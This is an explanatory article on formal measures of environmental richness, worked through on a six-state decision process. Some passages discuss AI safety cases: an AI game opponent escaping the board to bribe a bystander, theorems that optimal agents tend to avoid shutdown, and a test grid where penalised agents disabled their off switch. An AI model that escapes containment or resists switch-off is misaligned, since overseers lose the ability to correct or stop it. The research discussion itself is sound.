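# Formal measures of environmental richness: reachability, empowerment and option counts

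## Rich and narrow environments, and what it means for a constraint to fail

Environmental richness is an informal term for how many different ways an agent can bring about outcomes in an environment. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. Writers on AI safety use the idea to explain why a rule can hold in one setting and break in another. The person who makes a rule can check every way of doing something if there are only a few, but if there are very many, there may well be a way around the rule that nobody thought of. Researchers in information theory, reinforcement learning and AI safety have tried to quantify richness.

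Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can be a narrow environment or a rich one, depending on whether a player can act outside the game. The game has 5,478 positions by the count in Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026), or 765 if rotations and reflections of a position count as one. People can learn to play it perfectly, so even a perfect opponent can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page of a wiki on AI alignment, gives that example and then considers an opponent that is a program on a real computer. If the program could make some of its transistors work as a radio, as an evolved circuit once did, it might get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face.

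The usual definition of a rich domain has two parts. According to *Rich domain*, a page on the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment research), a domain is rich to the extent that both of these hold:

1. The space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search it for all the best ones.
2. Nothing in the known mechanics of the domain lets us easily set an absolute bound, so we cannot rule out that some event will happen or that some goal is within reach.

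The word "irregular" matters in the first part. Nim, a game in which players take counters from heaps, can have any number of positions, but a short arithmetic rule finds a winning move whenever one exists. The second part is about guarantees. A bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, however strong the player, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can be sure of that without searching any lines of play.

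People who use the definition disagree about chess. In *Logical game*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines "logical" chess, a universe containing only the board and two players, with the rules of the game as its unalterable physics. He counts logical chess as not rich and real-world chess as rich, because in the real world a player can bribe the opponent, drug them, or rearrange the pieces while they look away. His example of an indisputably narrow case is logical noughts and crosses. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* joins the two parts of the definition with "or" where the wiki has "and". Chess then counts as rich because nobody can find all its best strategies, and geopolitics because nobody can bound what is achievable in it.

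The difference matters for constraints. To predict every move of Deep Blue, the chess computer, you would have to play at least as well as it does, but you can still be sure that its bishops will stay on their colours. A limit on behaviour can therefore be reliable even when the behaviour is unpredictable, so long as the limit rests on the mechanics of the domain and those mechanics are fully known. Someone who relies on a rule should worry about failure on the second part of the definition.

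Neither version gives a number. "To the extent that" suggests a scale, but there is no unit, and whether a domain counts as rich depends on who is judging, since a domain too large for a child to search may be small for an adult or trivial for a computer. Counting board positions would give a number, but it would not match the wiki's definition. Plaat gives about 10^47 positions for chess and 10^170 for Go, so the count puts Go far above noughts and crosses. By the wiki's definition, noughts and crosses played in a real room, with bystanders and wiring, is rich, while Go with nothing outside the board is not.

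Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* comes closest to giving a figure. Its title claim is vague, and for practical purposes the page replaces it with a probability: people should give at least a one-in-three chance that they cannot contain a superintelligence's strategies within what they can imagine. The exception is a system whose options are no more complicated than those of an oracle that reports whether statements are provable in standard set theory. Because this probability is a degree of belief about an agent and its observers rather than a measure of an environment, it cannot be used to compare two environments.

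### States, actions and policies

Much of the work on richness starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model that defines the things to be counted. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it in detail. At each time step, the environment is in some state *s*, and the agent chooses an action *a* from those available in that state. The environment then moves to a next state *s′* with probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

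A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. At each step the agent receives a number called a reward, and its objective is to maximize the expected total reward. A policy that does so is optimal for that reward.

The textbook's small example is a robot that collects empty soda cans. It has two states, high battery and low battery. With a high battery it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and with a low battery it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may run out, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

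The robot has two states because someone chose to describe it that way. They could have added the robot's position, or the mood of the people in the office. Sutton and Barto call such choices "more art than science" at present. They treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so even a robot's own motors usually fall outside the agent.

This limits what any measure can show. A number computed from an MDP describes the model, and an MDP of noughts and crosses with 5,478 states has no state for the bystander. Such omissions are most likely in rich domains, where they do the most harm, because, as Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* observes, rich domains are more likely to have rules that we do not know. Its example is an 11th-century reader with the plans of an air conditioner. The reader might well see the sense in running cool river water over the surfaces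 of a house, but would not recognise the drawing as a way of cooling it, and would be very unlikely to have put "air conditioner" on a list of possible states.

### The six-state example

The following environment is small enough to work through by hand. It has six states, and every transition is certain.

| State | What it stands for | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|---|
| S | Start | O or H |
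| O | Switched off | O only |
| H | Hub | A, B or C |
| A | Permitted outcome | A only |
| B | Permitted outcome | B only |
| C | Forbidden outcome | C only |

The agent makes at most two real choices. At S it either goes to O, where it is switched off, or moves on to the hub H. At H it picks A, B or C. Once the agent enters O, A, B or C, it stays there whatever it does. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call these "terminal states" in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and they often model an agent's shutdown as one.

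From S there are four possible trajectories, one ending in each permanent state. There are six policies, because a policy also specifies what the agent would do in states it never visits. Three of the six take the agent straight to O and differ only in what it would do at H.

The rewards are deliberately left unspecified. The agent stays in its last state forever and collects that state's reward repeatedly, so any reward it collected at H on the way soon stops mattering. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore goes to whichever of O, A, B and C has the highest reward.

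### Three senses in which a constraint fails

A constraint's forbidden set is the set of states or trajectories it is meant to rule out. For the rule "never enter state C", that set contains only C. A claim that the rule fails could mean any of three things.

They may mean that breaking it is *possible*. The agent can get from S to H and from H to C, so it can reach the forbidden set. This does not depend on what the agent wants. If an engineer removes the arrow from H to C, the agent cannot get to C, however large the reward or clever the agent, just as the white-square bishop cannot move to a black square. In an environment with chance, a breach is possible if its probability is above zero.

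They may mean that breaking it is *favoured*, that is, optimal for the agent's objective. In the six-state example, this happens when C has a higher reward than O, A and B. (If C ties with A for the highest reward, keeping the rule and breaking it are equally good.) Whether breaking the rule is favoured depends on both the environment and the objective, so the same six states with the same arrows give a safe agent under one reward and an unsafe one under another.

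Or they may mean that somebody has *observed* the agent breaking it. This is a fact about a particular agent on a particular occasion, and it can differ from what is favoured. An agent whose best outcome is A may blunder into C while it is still learning. Another agent may have C as its best outcome but never reach it, because nothing in its training led it to try. Turner and colleagues prove their results about optimal policies and leave learned, real-world policies to future work. Theorems like these are evidence about what is favoured, but do not by themselves predict what an experimenter will observe.

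The three senses also differ in a less artificial example, the can-collecting robot. If its rule is "never run flat", a breach is possible whenever it can search on a low battery. If each such search carries only a tiny risk of running flat, the best policy is to keep searching and accept an occasional rescue. Breaking the rule is then favoured, even though running flat is the worst single outcome for the robot. A robot that follows this policy may still get through a week of tests without running flat.

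A breach can be favoured only if it is possible. The same is true of an observed breach, if the model is right. If an agent reaches a state that the model classed as unreachable, the model left something out. For example, a proof that an opponent cannot win at noughts and crosses covers only the moves of the game, so it does not rule out the opponent punching the other player.

### Exclusion and confinement

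We can call "never enter state C" an exclusion constraint, because it rules out one outcome and permits the rest. "Switch off when told to" is a confinement constraint, because it permits only a few outcomes. If the order arrives at S, the agent may go only to O, and it disobeys as soon as it enters H, whatever it does afterwards.

When every state is listed, the two constraints differ only in how many states they forbid, since one could write the order to switch off as "never enter H, A, B or C". The difference still has large consequences. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0. The agent does best by going through H to A. It gains nothing from entering C, so the exclusion constraint holds without anyone enforcing it. The confinement constraint fails, and the agent's only reason to avoid being switched off is that A has a reward and O does not.

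In general, the agent favours entering C only if C outranks all the alternatives, and it favours obeying the order to switch off only if O does. Both conditions are demanding, but meeting the first makes the exclusion constraint fail, while meeting the second makes the confinement constraint succeed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines the argument of Turner and colleagues, describes the confinement case they consider: because many models make shutdown a single permanent state, only a very particular reward function will encourage an agent to shut down.

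If we add a state D that the agent can enter from H, the exclusion constraint still covers only C, so it does not rule out D even if D is harmful too. The order to switch off covers D without anyone having to foresee it, which is why confinement is attractive in an environment whose states nobody can list. However, O now has to outrank four alternatives instead of three.

Another way to confine an agent is to take away the alternatives themselves. Arbital describes this as one approach to an "Oracle", an AI system built to answer questions. The designers would restrict the Oracle's options so drastically that the domain becomes narrow from its point of view, and they would have to know this well enough to go ahead. The second requirement seems harder to meet, because it needs the absolute bound that a rich domain does not supply.

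### What there is to count

Even with only six states, a measure of richness could count different things. It could count destinations, the states where the agent can end up, or it could count the routes to them. In the example, each destination has a single route, but a new arrow from S straight to A would give A a second route without adding a destination.

Distinguishable effects are different again. If chance alone sent the agent from H to A, B or C, all three would still be within reach, but the agent's choice at H would not affect where it ended up. The last candidate is attainable goals, the range of objectives on which an agent could do well from its current state. At S the agent can reach whichever permanent state its reward ranks highest, while at O it can do well only if its reward favours being switched off.

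## Counting the states an agent can reach

The most direct measure of richness is the number of states an agent can reach. The *n*-step reachable set of a state *s* contains every state the agent can reach from *s* in at most *n* steps, including *s* itself. With no limit on *n*, the set contains every state that some policy can lead to from *s*, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* writes as Reach(*s*).

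Breadth-first search can find the set. It begins with a list containing only the starting state. Each round, it follows every arrow out of the states added in the previous round and adds any new states to the list. After *n* rounds, the list is the *n*-step reachable set. If a round adds nothing, the search can stop, because later rounds would have no new arrows to follow.

In the six-state example, a search from S adds O and H in the first round. In the second round, O leads only to itself, while H adds A, B and C. The reachable set therefore has six members from S, four from H and one from O. This fits the intuition that an agent at the hub has more open to it than an agent that is switched off.

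Some researchers count the states an agent could occupy after *exactly* n steps. After exactly two steps from S, the agent must be in O, A, B or C, so the count is four instead of six. Published counts are comparable only if they use the same convention.

### Chance, time and continuous spaces

If the environment involves chance, "can reach" might mean reaching a state with any probability above zero. If the move from H is random, leading to A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, the count from S is still six. The highest probability of reaching each state is more informative. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the probability of reaching a set of target states within *k* steps under a given policy, then takes the maximum and minimum over all policies. In the altered example, the maximum from S is 1 for S, O and H but only 1/3 for A, B and C, which gives a total of 4.

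The maximum is taken over every policy, including ones the agent would never find. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a hackathon entry, gives the example of a Rubik's cube. Even someone who has no idea how to solve the cube can in principle reach every arrangement, so the best-policy probability of reaching any given arrangement is 1 for both a novice and a champion.

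A state a thousand steps away may also be worth less to an agent than one next door. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define discounted reachability as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies of E[*γ*^*N*],

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A state one step away scores *γ*, a state two steps away scores *γ*², and an unreachable state scores 0. As *γ* approaches 1, the formula approaches the best probability of ever arriving. Adding up the scores gives a discounted count:

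| Starting state | States within 1 step | States within 2 steps | Discounted count, *γ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | 6 | 5.23 |
| H | 4 | 4 | 3.70 |
| O | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The time limit can change the ranking. H comes out ahead of S within one step and behind it within two.

An agent in a continuous space can usually reach infinitely many states, so the natural replacement for a count is a volume, which depends on the units used. For example, if the state of a cart on a track consists of its position and speed, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the area of its reachable region by 10,000. The ratio of two regions' areas does not depend on the units, but it can change if speed is replaced by its logarithm. A reachable set can also contain infinitely many points and still have zero volume, as it does for a bead that slides along a bent wire in a room.

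Finite environments can be too large to search. Breadth-first search checks each reachable state and transition once, so it is fast when there are few of them. But a panel of 30 on-off switches has over a billion states, and each additional switch doubles the number. We can calculate the count without a search if the agent can flip every switch freely, but there may be no shortcut if the switches affect one another in irregular ways.

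Comparing every pair of states takes even more computation. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) contrasts the small grids of earlier safety research, which had dozens of states, with SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life that has billions. The paper points out that the work of estimating reachability between all states grows with the square of their number, which means 10^18 pairs for a billion states.

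### Relative reachability

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind wanted to discourage an agent from doing needless damage without having to list every kind of damage in advance. Earlier researchers had required the agent to keep its starting state reachable. That rule would prevent an agent from ever making an omelette, because it cannot restore broken eggs. If the rule becomes a penalty, the agent receives the full penalty for its first irreversible act and none for later ones, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one.

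Relative reachability replaces the single starting state with a comparison across all states. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline state *s′* to compare with the current state *s*. It may be the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start (the inaction baseline), or the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing instead of its last action (the stepwise inaction baseline).
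2. For every state *x*, work out the loss in reachability, *R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*).
3. Replace negative values with zero, so that a loss counts and a gain does not. This is the truncated difference.
4. Add up the results and divide by the number of states.

The agent's reward at each step is then its task reward minus *β* times this average, where the designer chooses *β*.

In Krakovna and colleagues' worked example, a room has two vases, so there are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four are reachable when both vases are intact. If the agent then breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states, and the penalty is 2/4. If the baseline is instead a room in which only the second vase is broken, two states are reachable from each room, but the penalty is 1/4 because one state reachable from the baseline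 is not reachable from the current room. Comparing the number of reachable states would give no penalty in this case, and neither would comparing empowerment, which in a deterministic environment is the logarithm of such a number.

The team tested the penalty on small grids with 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it behaved as they feared.

| Grid | Feared behaviour | Score with no penalty | Score with relative reachability |
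|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner, where it is stuck | 0 | Near 1 with every baseline |
| Sushi | Taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it | 0.8 | 0 with the starting-state baseline, near 1 with the others |
| Vase | Rescuing a vase from the belt for a reward, then putting it back to break | 0.98 | 0 with the inaction baseline and discounting, high with the stepwise baseline |

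The simpler penalty, for losing access to the baseline state, scored 0 on the Box grid with every baseline tested. Once the agent moves the box in any direction, it cannot restore the starting position, so it had no reason to avoid the corner.

The Box grid is the only one where relative reachability prevents damage that an unpenalised agent reliably does. On the other two grids, the unpenalised agent mostly behaved well, and the experimenters were testing whether the penalty would make its behaviour worse. They also tuned *β* separately for each penalty and grid, using a performance score hidden from the agent. The results show that a suitable *β* exists, but a designer who does not already know what good behaviour looks like might not find it.

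A fourth grid had an off switch that the agent could disable. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses (the truncated difference) disabled it, while agents penalised for gains as well left it alone. The six-state example shows why. Suppose an order to switch off has arrived, so doing nothing at S leads to O. The baseline is then O, from which only O is reachable. If the agent goes to H instead, it loses access to O and gains access to H, A, B and C. The truncated penalty for disobeying is therefore 1/6, while the penalty on all changes is 5/6. Counting gains helps here, but it also discourages the agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

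In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) found the same weakness when they used an off-switch test to compare relative reachability with their own method, attainable utility preservation. Their method measures the agent's ability to do well on each of a set of reward functions, rather than its ability to reach each state, and penalises both increases and decreases in that ability.

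In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derived a successor to relative reachability from the idea that people may later want the agent to do something else. The agent earns a bonus for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task, provided the task would also have been possible under the baseline. In deterministic environments, this bonus gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

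On a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, agents with no bonus and agents with a bonus for reversibility both averaged two side effects per episode, while agents with the exact future-task bonus had none. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation averaged about one side effect, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also reversed their advice about baselines, recommending comparison with inaction since the start instead of the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to shut the door.

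Some recent work on language-model agents avoids listing states by classifying actions according to whether anyone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a reversibility ratio that depends on the tools available and is known before the agent starts. The classification can be contentious. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compiled a registry of 536 software tools, and their draft labels differed from the tools' own annotations in 118 of the 481 cases they could compare.

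### Counting another agent's choices

An agent could also use a count of reachable states to help somebody whose goals it does not know. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the choices of another agent, the leader. Their "discrete choice" is the number of states the leader might be in after exactly *n* steps. The helper maximises the sum of this count over time, with later counts discounted. The discount depends on when the leader has the choice, not on how far away the states are.

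The count depends on the leader's policy. In the same environment, a leader at S that picks its moves at random could be in any of four states after two steps, whereas one that always heads for A could be in only one. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a leader that favours better actions but doesn't always choose them, so the states it reaches still vary.

In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when the look-ahead *n* was long and the discounting mild, but did nothing useful when the look-ahead was short and the discounting heavy. In another grid, the apple was in a dead end and the leader needed no help. A helper with a short look-ahead and mild discounting blocked the entrance, because the leader could reach few states from inside the dead end. With a longer look-ahead, the helper did not block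 it.

The team also ran larger tests, a foraging game and a game of tag. In foraging, the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward, and in tag it did better. But in these games the team measured how unpredictable the leader's next action was instead of counting reachable states, so the results are only weak evidence for counting them.

The dead-end failure illustrates a general complaint in *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* that a count treats desirable and useless states alike. In its example, a helper can push a box into a large room, where a person could put it in eight places, or into a corridor with two or three. The count is higher for the room, but the person's target is in the corridor. A helper could also inflate the count by giving someone a vast number of ways to rearrange the sand in a desert.

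### Five ways of being off

The sand example works because the number of states depends on how finely a modeller describes the world. The same is true of the six-state example. Suppose the machine has a standby light that can show five colours, and the agent picks one as it shuts down. A modeller who records the colour would replace O with an "off" hub that leads to five off-states. The reachable set from S would then contain S, H, A, B, C, the off hub and the five off-states, so the count would rise from 6 to 11 though nothing of interest has changed.

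The ranking also reverses. The agent could previously reach four states from H and one from O. It can still reach four from H, but it can now reach six from the off hub, so by this count switching off keeps more options open than carrying on.

The ranking under relative reachability also reverses. With S as the baseline and no discounting, the penalty was 2/6 for moving to H and 5/6 for moving to O. In the new model, it is 7/11 for moving to H and 5/11 for moving to the off hub. An agent that chose its first move by this penalty alone would go to H under the old description and switch itself off under the new one. The agent's ability to break the rule "never enter state C" is unchanged, because C is still two steps from S.

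### Repairing the count

The obvious repair is to merge states that behave alike, and bisimulation is a standard way to do this in computer science. Two states merge if they have the same label and if, for every action in either state, the other has an action that leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities. If all five off-states have the label "off", they merge with each other and with the off hub.

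However, the count depends on the labels. A, B and C also behave alike, since the agent stays in each of them forever. Without labels, all six original states would merge into one, because the agent can take another step from any of them and nothing else would distinguish them. If the labels are "in progress", "off", "permitted" and "forbidden", A and B merge and the count from S is five. If A and B have different labels, it is six. Someone therefore has to decide which distinctions matter before merging can remove the rest.

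Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, learned from human feedback, since people value access to some states much more than others. If the off hub and its five off-states share the weight that O used to have, the weighted count from S goes back to six. Weighting every state equally is also a choice, and it caused the problem here. The original aim was to spare designers from specifying what matters, but choosing weights brings back part of that work, and a state nobody has thought of will not have a sensible weight.

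Their paper also has a version for large spaces that gives an agent partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target when it can't reach the target exactly. This version still double counts the off-states, because each of the five adds its own term to the sum.

A third repair is to drop the list of states and let a program learn which differences matter. For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues had an agent move at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a neural network to compress each observation into a single number. They used that number as a reward function and penalised the main agent for changing how much of this reward it could obtain.

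The researchers measured side effects by the disturbance to green cells, which was not counted in the agent's task reward. On one task, the penalised agent caused 61% fewer side effects and earned 11% more reward than an agent trained by the same algorithm without the penalty. On another, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. Results were worse on most tasks when the researchers replaced the trained network with a random compression, so training it seems to have helped.

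Even so, a network like this learns to reproduce what the agent sees. It will keep the differences that matter to people only if they appeared in what the agent saw while exploring and are prominent enough to survive the compression. It might keep a brightly coloured standby light but lose a small, dangerous difference between B and C.

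## Counting routes: branching, path growth and path entropy

A count of states does not show how many routes lead to each one. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions but 255,168 possible games, because players can reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order. If richness means having many ways to bring about an outcome, counting routes seems to measure it better than counting states.

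### Branching and the size of a game

The branching factor *b* of a game is the number of legal moves in a typical position. If a game lasts *d* moves, there are about *b*^*d* ways to play it, since each move multiplies the number by *b*. Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016), who built the Go program AlphaGo, put *b* at about 35 and *d* at about 80 for chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go. This gives roughly 3 × 10^123 sequences of moves for chess and 5 × 10^359 for Go.

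Claude Shannon made a similar estimate for chess in 1950. Hsu (2025) explains in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* that Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in each position, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about 1,000 possibilities. Forty such pairs give 10^120. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Shannon put the number of positions at 10^43, so on his estimates there are 10^77 games for every position. All of these numbers are rough. Using a branching factor of 30 instead of 35 over 80 moves divides the total number of games by more than 200,000.

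Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the two counts as "state-space complexity" (the positions players can reach) and "game-tree complexity". The difference mattered in his work on go-moku, a game of getting five stones in a row. His program stored positions it had already solved, so it could stop whenever a new line of play reached one of them. Several times, this cut a search from hundreds of thousands of nodes to a few thousand.

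Breadth-first search works the same way, since it examines each state only once, however many routes lead there. Routes matter more if the rule concerns the order of events, such as "never visit A before B".

### Counting routes with a matrix

A typical branching factor is not much use when some states have many exits and others have one. An adjacency matrix gives an exact count. It has a row and a column for every state, with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if there is an arrow from *i* to *j*, and a 0 otherwise. If we call this matrix *M* and multiply it by itself, the entry for *i* and *j* is

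*M*²(*i*, *j*) = Σ over *k* of *M*(*i*, *k*) × *M*(*k*, *j*).

Each term is 1 if the agent can go from *i* to *k* and then from *k* to *j*, and 0 if it can't, so the sum is the number of two-step routes from *i* to *j*. By the same reasoning, the entries of *M*^*n* give the number of *n*-step routes. Adding up the row for S gives the total number of *n*-step routes from S.

In the six-state example, that total is 2 for one step and 4 for any larger number, because the agent has no choices after it leaves H. If the agent can instead move freely among A, B and C, or stay at any of them, the total for *n* steps is 1 + 3^(*n*−1). One route still goes to O and remains there. Every other route goes to H, after which the agent has three choices at each of the remaining *n* − 1 steps. For ten steps the total is 19,684, although the agent can still reach only six states.

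Topological entropy measures how fast the number of routes grows as they get longer. If *N* is the number of *n*-step routes, it is the limit of log(*N*)/*n* as *n* increases. It equals the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of *M*, with *M* restricted to the states the agent can reach. An eigenvalue is a factor by which *M* stretches some vector without changing its direction, so multiplying by *M* repeatedly makes the largest one dominate. When the agent can move freely among A, B and C, the largest eigenvalue is 3, so the topological entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per step. In the original example, the largest eigenvalue is 1, so the topological entropy is zero.

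This growth rate removes the need to choose *n*, but it is very coarse. With free movement it is 1.58 bits from S, H, A, B and C, and only O has a different value. An agent that needs a thousand steps to reach a region with many choices gets the same score as an agent already there.

### Causal entropic forces

Path entropy measures how unpredictable an agent's route is, which depends on both the number of routes and the probability of each. If an agent in the original six-state example picks an arrow at random in each state, it goes to O with probability 1/2 and to each of A, B and C with probability 1/6. The entropy of its route is 1.79 bits. Making all four routes equally likely raises the entropy to 2 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 4, which is the maximum for four routes.

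Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that intelligent behaviour might come from keeping many futures open. They considered physical systems subject to random disturbances. The causal path entropy *S*_c of a state *X* is the entropy of all the paths the system might follow from *X* over a period *τ*. They then added a force that pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy increases fastest:

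*F* = *T*_c ∇*S*_c(*X*, *τ*),

where *T*_c sets the strength of the force. They simulated it in four systems:

- A particle in a box moved to the centre.
- A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it.
- A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc inside.
- Two discs in separate compartments pulled on the two ends of a string together, and so brought an object within reach.

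Wissner-Gross and Freer compared the last two results to tool use and cooperation in animals. The pole and puzzle results required a force strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics and a period *τ* long enough to cover those dynamics. For the pole, *τ* had to be longer than the time it takes to swing through a semicircle. The string puzzle was also set up to favor cooperation, since the masses and drag made pulling together much more effective than pulling alone.

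Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula does not explain these results. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. In the simulated systems, the random disturbance has the same spread in every state, so every step adds the same amount of entropy. The total is therefore the same from every starting state, and the force is zero. Similarly, if every state had exactly *b* arrows leading out of it, there would be *b*^*n* *n*-step routes from each state and no reason to prefer one state to another.

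Kappen looked for ways around the problem. Walls that absorbed the particle would make the entropy vary from place to place, but the simulated objects bounce off the walls. Variables hidden from the calculation might account for the tool and string puzzles, though not for the particle or the pole. In continuous time the entropy is infinite, so it has to be measured relative to a reference motion, and Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one. These objections leave open what produced the behaviour in the simulations, but they do not show that the simulations failed to produce it.

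Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the force also vanishes if nothing is random. The six-state example therefore has no path entropy until we assign probabilities to the routes. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the idea to groups of animals, gives every available path the same probability, to assume as little as possible about what an agent will do.

### The maximum occupancy principle

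Another approach makes the agent's own choices the source of randomness. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, suggest that animals and other agents act to make their future paths as varied as possible, and seek food or safety only as a means to that. Under this maximum occupancy principle, the value of a state is the expected sum over time of

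*γ*^*t* × [*α* *H*(action) + *β* *H*(next state)].

The first *H* is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. The second is the entropy of the outcome of that action, which is zero if the action fully determines the outcome. *α* and *β* weight the two entropies, and *γ* discounts the future. The team proves that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that is smooth, gives more credit for less likely steps, and adds up over the steps of a path.

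When every transition is certain, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the best achievable value satisfies

*V*(*s*) = ln Σ over actions of exp(*γV*(*s′*)).

If we remove the discounting and stop after *n* steps, exp(*V*) follows the same rule as a route count, where the total from a state is the sum of the totals from the states one step ahead. *V* is then the logarithm of the number of *n*-step action sequences. The best policy picks each action in proportion to the number of sequences that follow it, which makes all *n*-step sequences equally likely.

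In the original six-state example, such an agent switches itself off with probability 1/4. If it can move freely among A, B and C and looks ten steps ahead, the probability falls to 1/19,684. It also enters C on 19,171 of the 19,684 routes, so it breaks the rule "never enter state C" about 97% of the time. In the same environment, an agent that gets its highest reward at A goes straight there and never enters C. We can use route counts to predict the behaviour of an agent that maximises them, but not of agents with other objectives.

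The experiments put agents in simulated worlds where they could die. In one, an agent with a limited store of energy lived in four rooms, each with food in a corner. The occupancy-maximising agent roamed through all four, but when its energy was low it went to the food with almost no variation. A second agent, rewarded for eating and given enough random moves to match the first agent's lifespan, spent most of its time near one food source. An agent that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the rooms.

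In another simulated world, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. The occupancy-maximising mouse led the cat around an obstacle and then took the food. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. The occupancy-maximising agents also swung a pole from side to side, while reward-seeking agents held it nearly still. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk and sometimes jump without any reward for doing so.

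Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, suggests that this apparently purposeful behaviour arises because maximising path entropy over time restrains the agent from simply maximising it at each step. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended the principle to agents that cannot see everything. Their agent lived on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners, and could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. It travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 times for an agent using active inference, a method that seeks preferred states and reliable observations. The two agents lived about equally long, and the researchers had tuned the second to choose its moves about as randomly as the first.

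These results show that long-run path entropy produces more than random wandering. However, the researchers tested their own principle in small simulated worlds, and the agents' caution about dying depends on the modelling choice to give a dead agent only one action, "stay", so that its future has no entropy.

### What inflates a route count

The choice matters because the principle counts actions even when they have no effect. Suppose the modeller gives the agent two actions at O instead of one, and both leave it switched off. Over ten steps, there are then 512 action sequences through O and 3 through H. An undiscounted occupancy-maximising agent therefore switches itself off with probability 512/515.

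The table compares this change with two others. Every version has the same six states.

| Version of the example | States reachable from S | Ten-step action sequences from S | Long-run growth, bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent may also wait at S | 6 | 39 | 0 |
| Two actions at O that do nothing | 6 | 515 | 1 |
| Free movement among A, B and C | 6 | 19,684 | 1.58 |

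Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues considered and rejected a way to handle redundant actions, which was to measure how far the agent's choices depart from a default policy instead of measuring their entropy directly. If the default gives every action equal probability, states with many actions no longer have an advantage, but the best policy is then to follow the default. The agent wanders at random, even into states where it dies. Merging actions that have the same effect is more promising, though somebody has to decide which effects count as the same, as with merging states.

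Waiting, the simplest kind of detour, raises the count from 4 to 39 because the agent can reach the same places later. Waiting does not affect the growth rate, but the ability to walk back and forth forever does.

Route counts also grow because they treat the same moves in a different order as a separate route. An agent on an open grid that moves north, south, east or west has 1,048,576 routes of ten steps, but these end on only 121 different squares, because going north and then east leads to the same square as going east and then north. Similarly, a person can turn on ten switches in 3,628,800 different orders, all of which leave the same ten switches on.

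Changing the horizon can reverse a comparison of route counts, as it can for reachable states. With two useless actions at O, an occupancy-maximising agent prefers H if it looks two steps ahead and O if it looks three steps ahead. Route counts also depend on the length of a step. If the agent with free movement makes twenty decisions in the time it used to make ten, its number of routes increases from 19,684 to over a billion.

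If *β* is above zero, an occupancy-maximising agent is also rewarded for unpredictable events that it does not control. In the four-room world, the researchers made one room move the agent at random, whatever it did. Agents with a larger *β* spent more time there, although agents that looked far enough ahead avoided it because they could not reliably get food. Empowerment, which measures the information an agent's actions carry into its future, does not reward this kind of noise.

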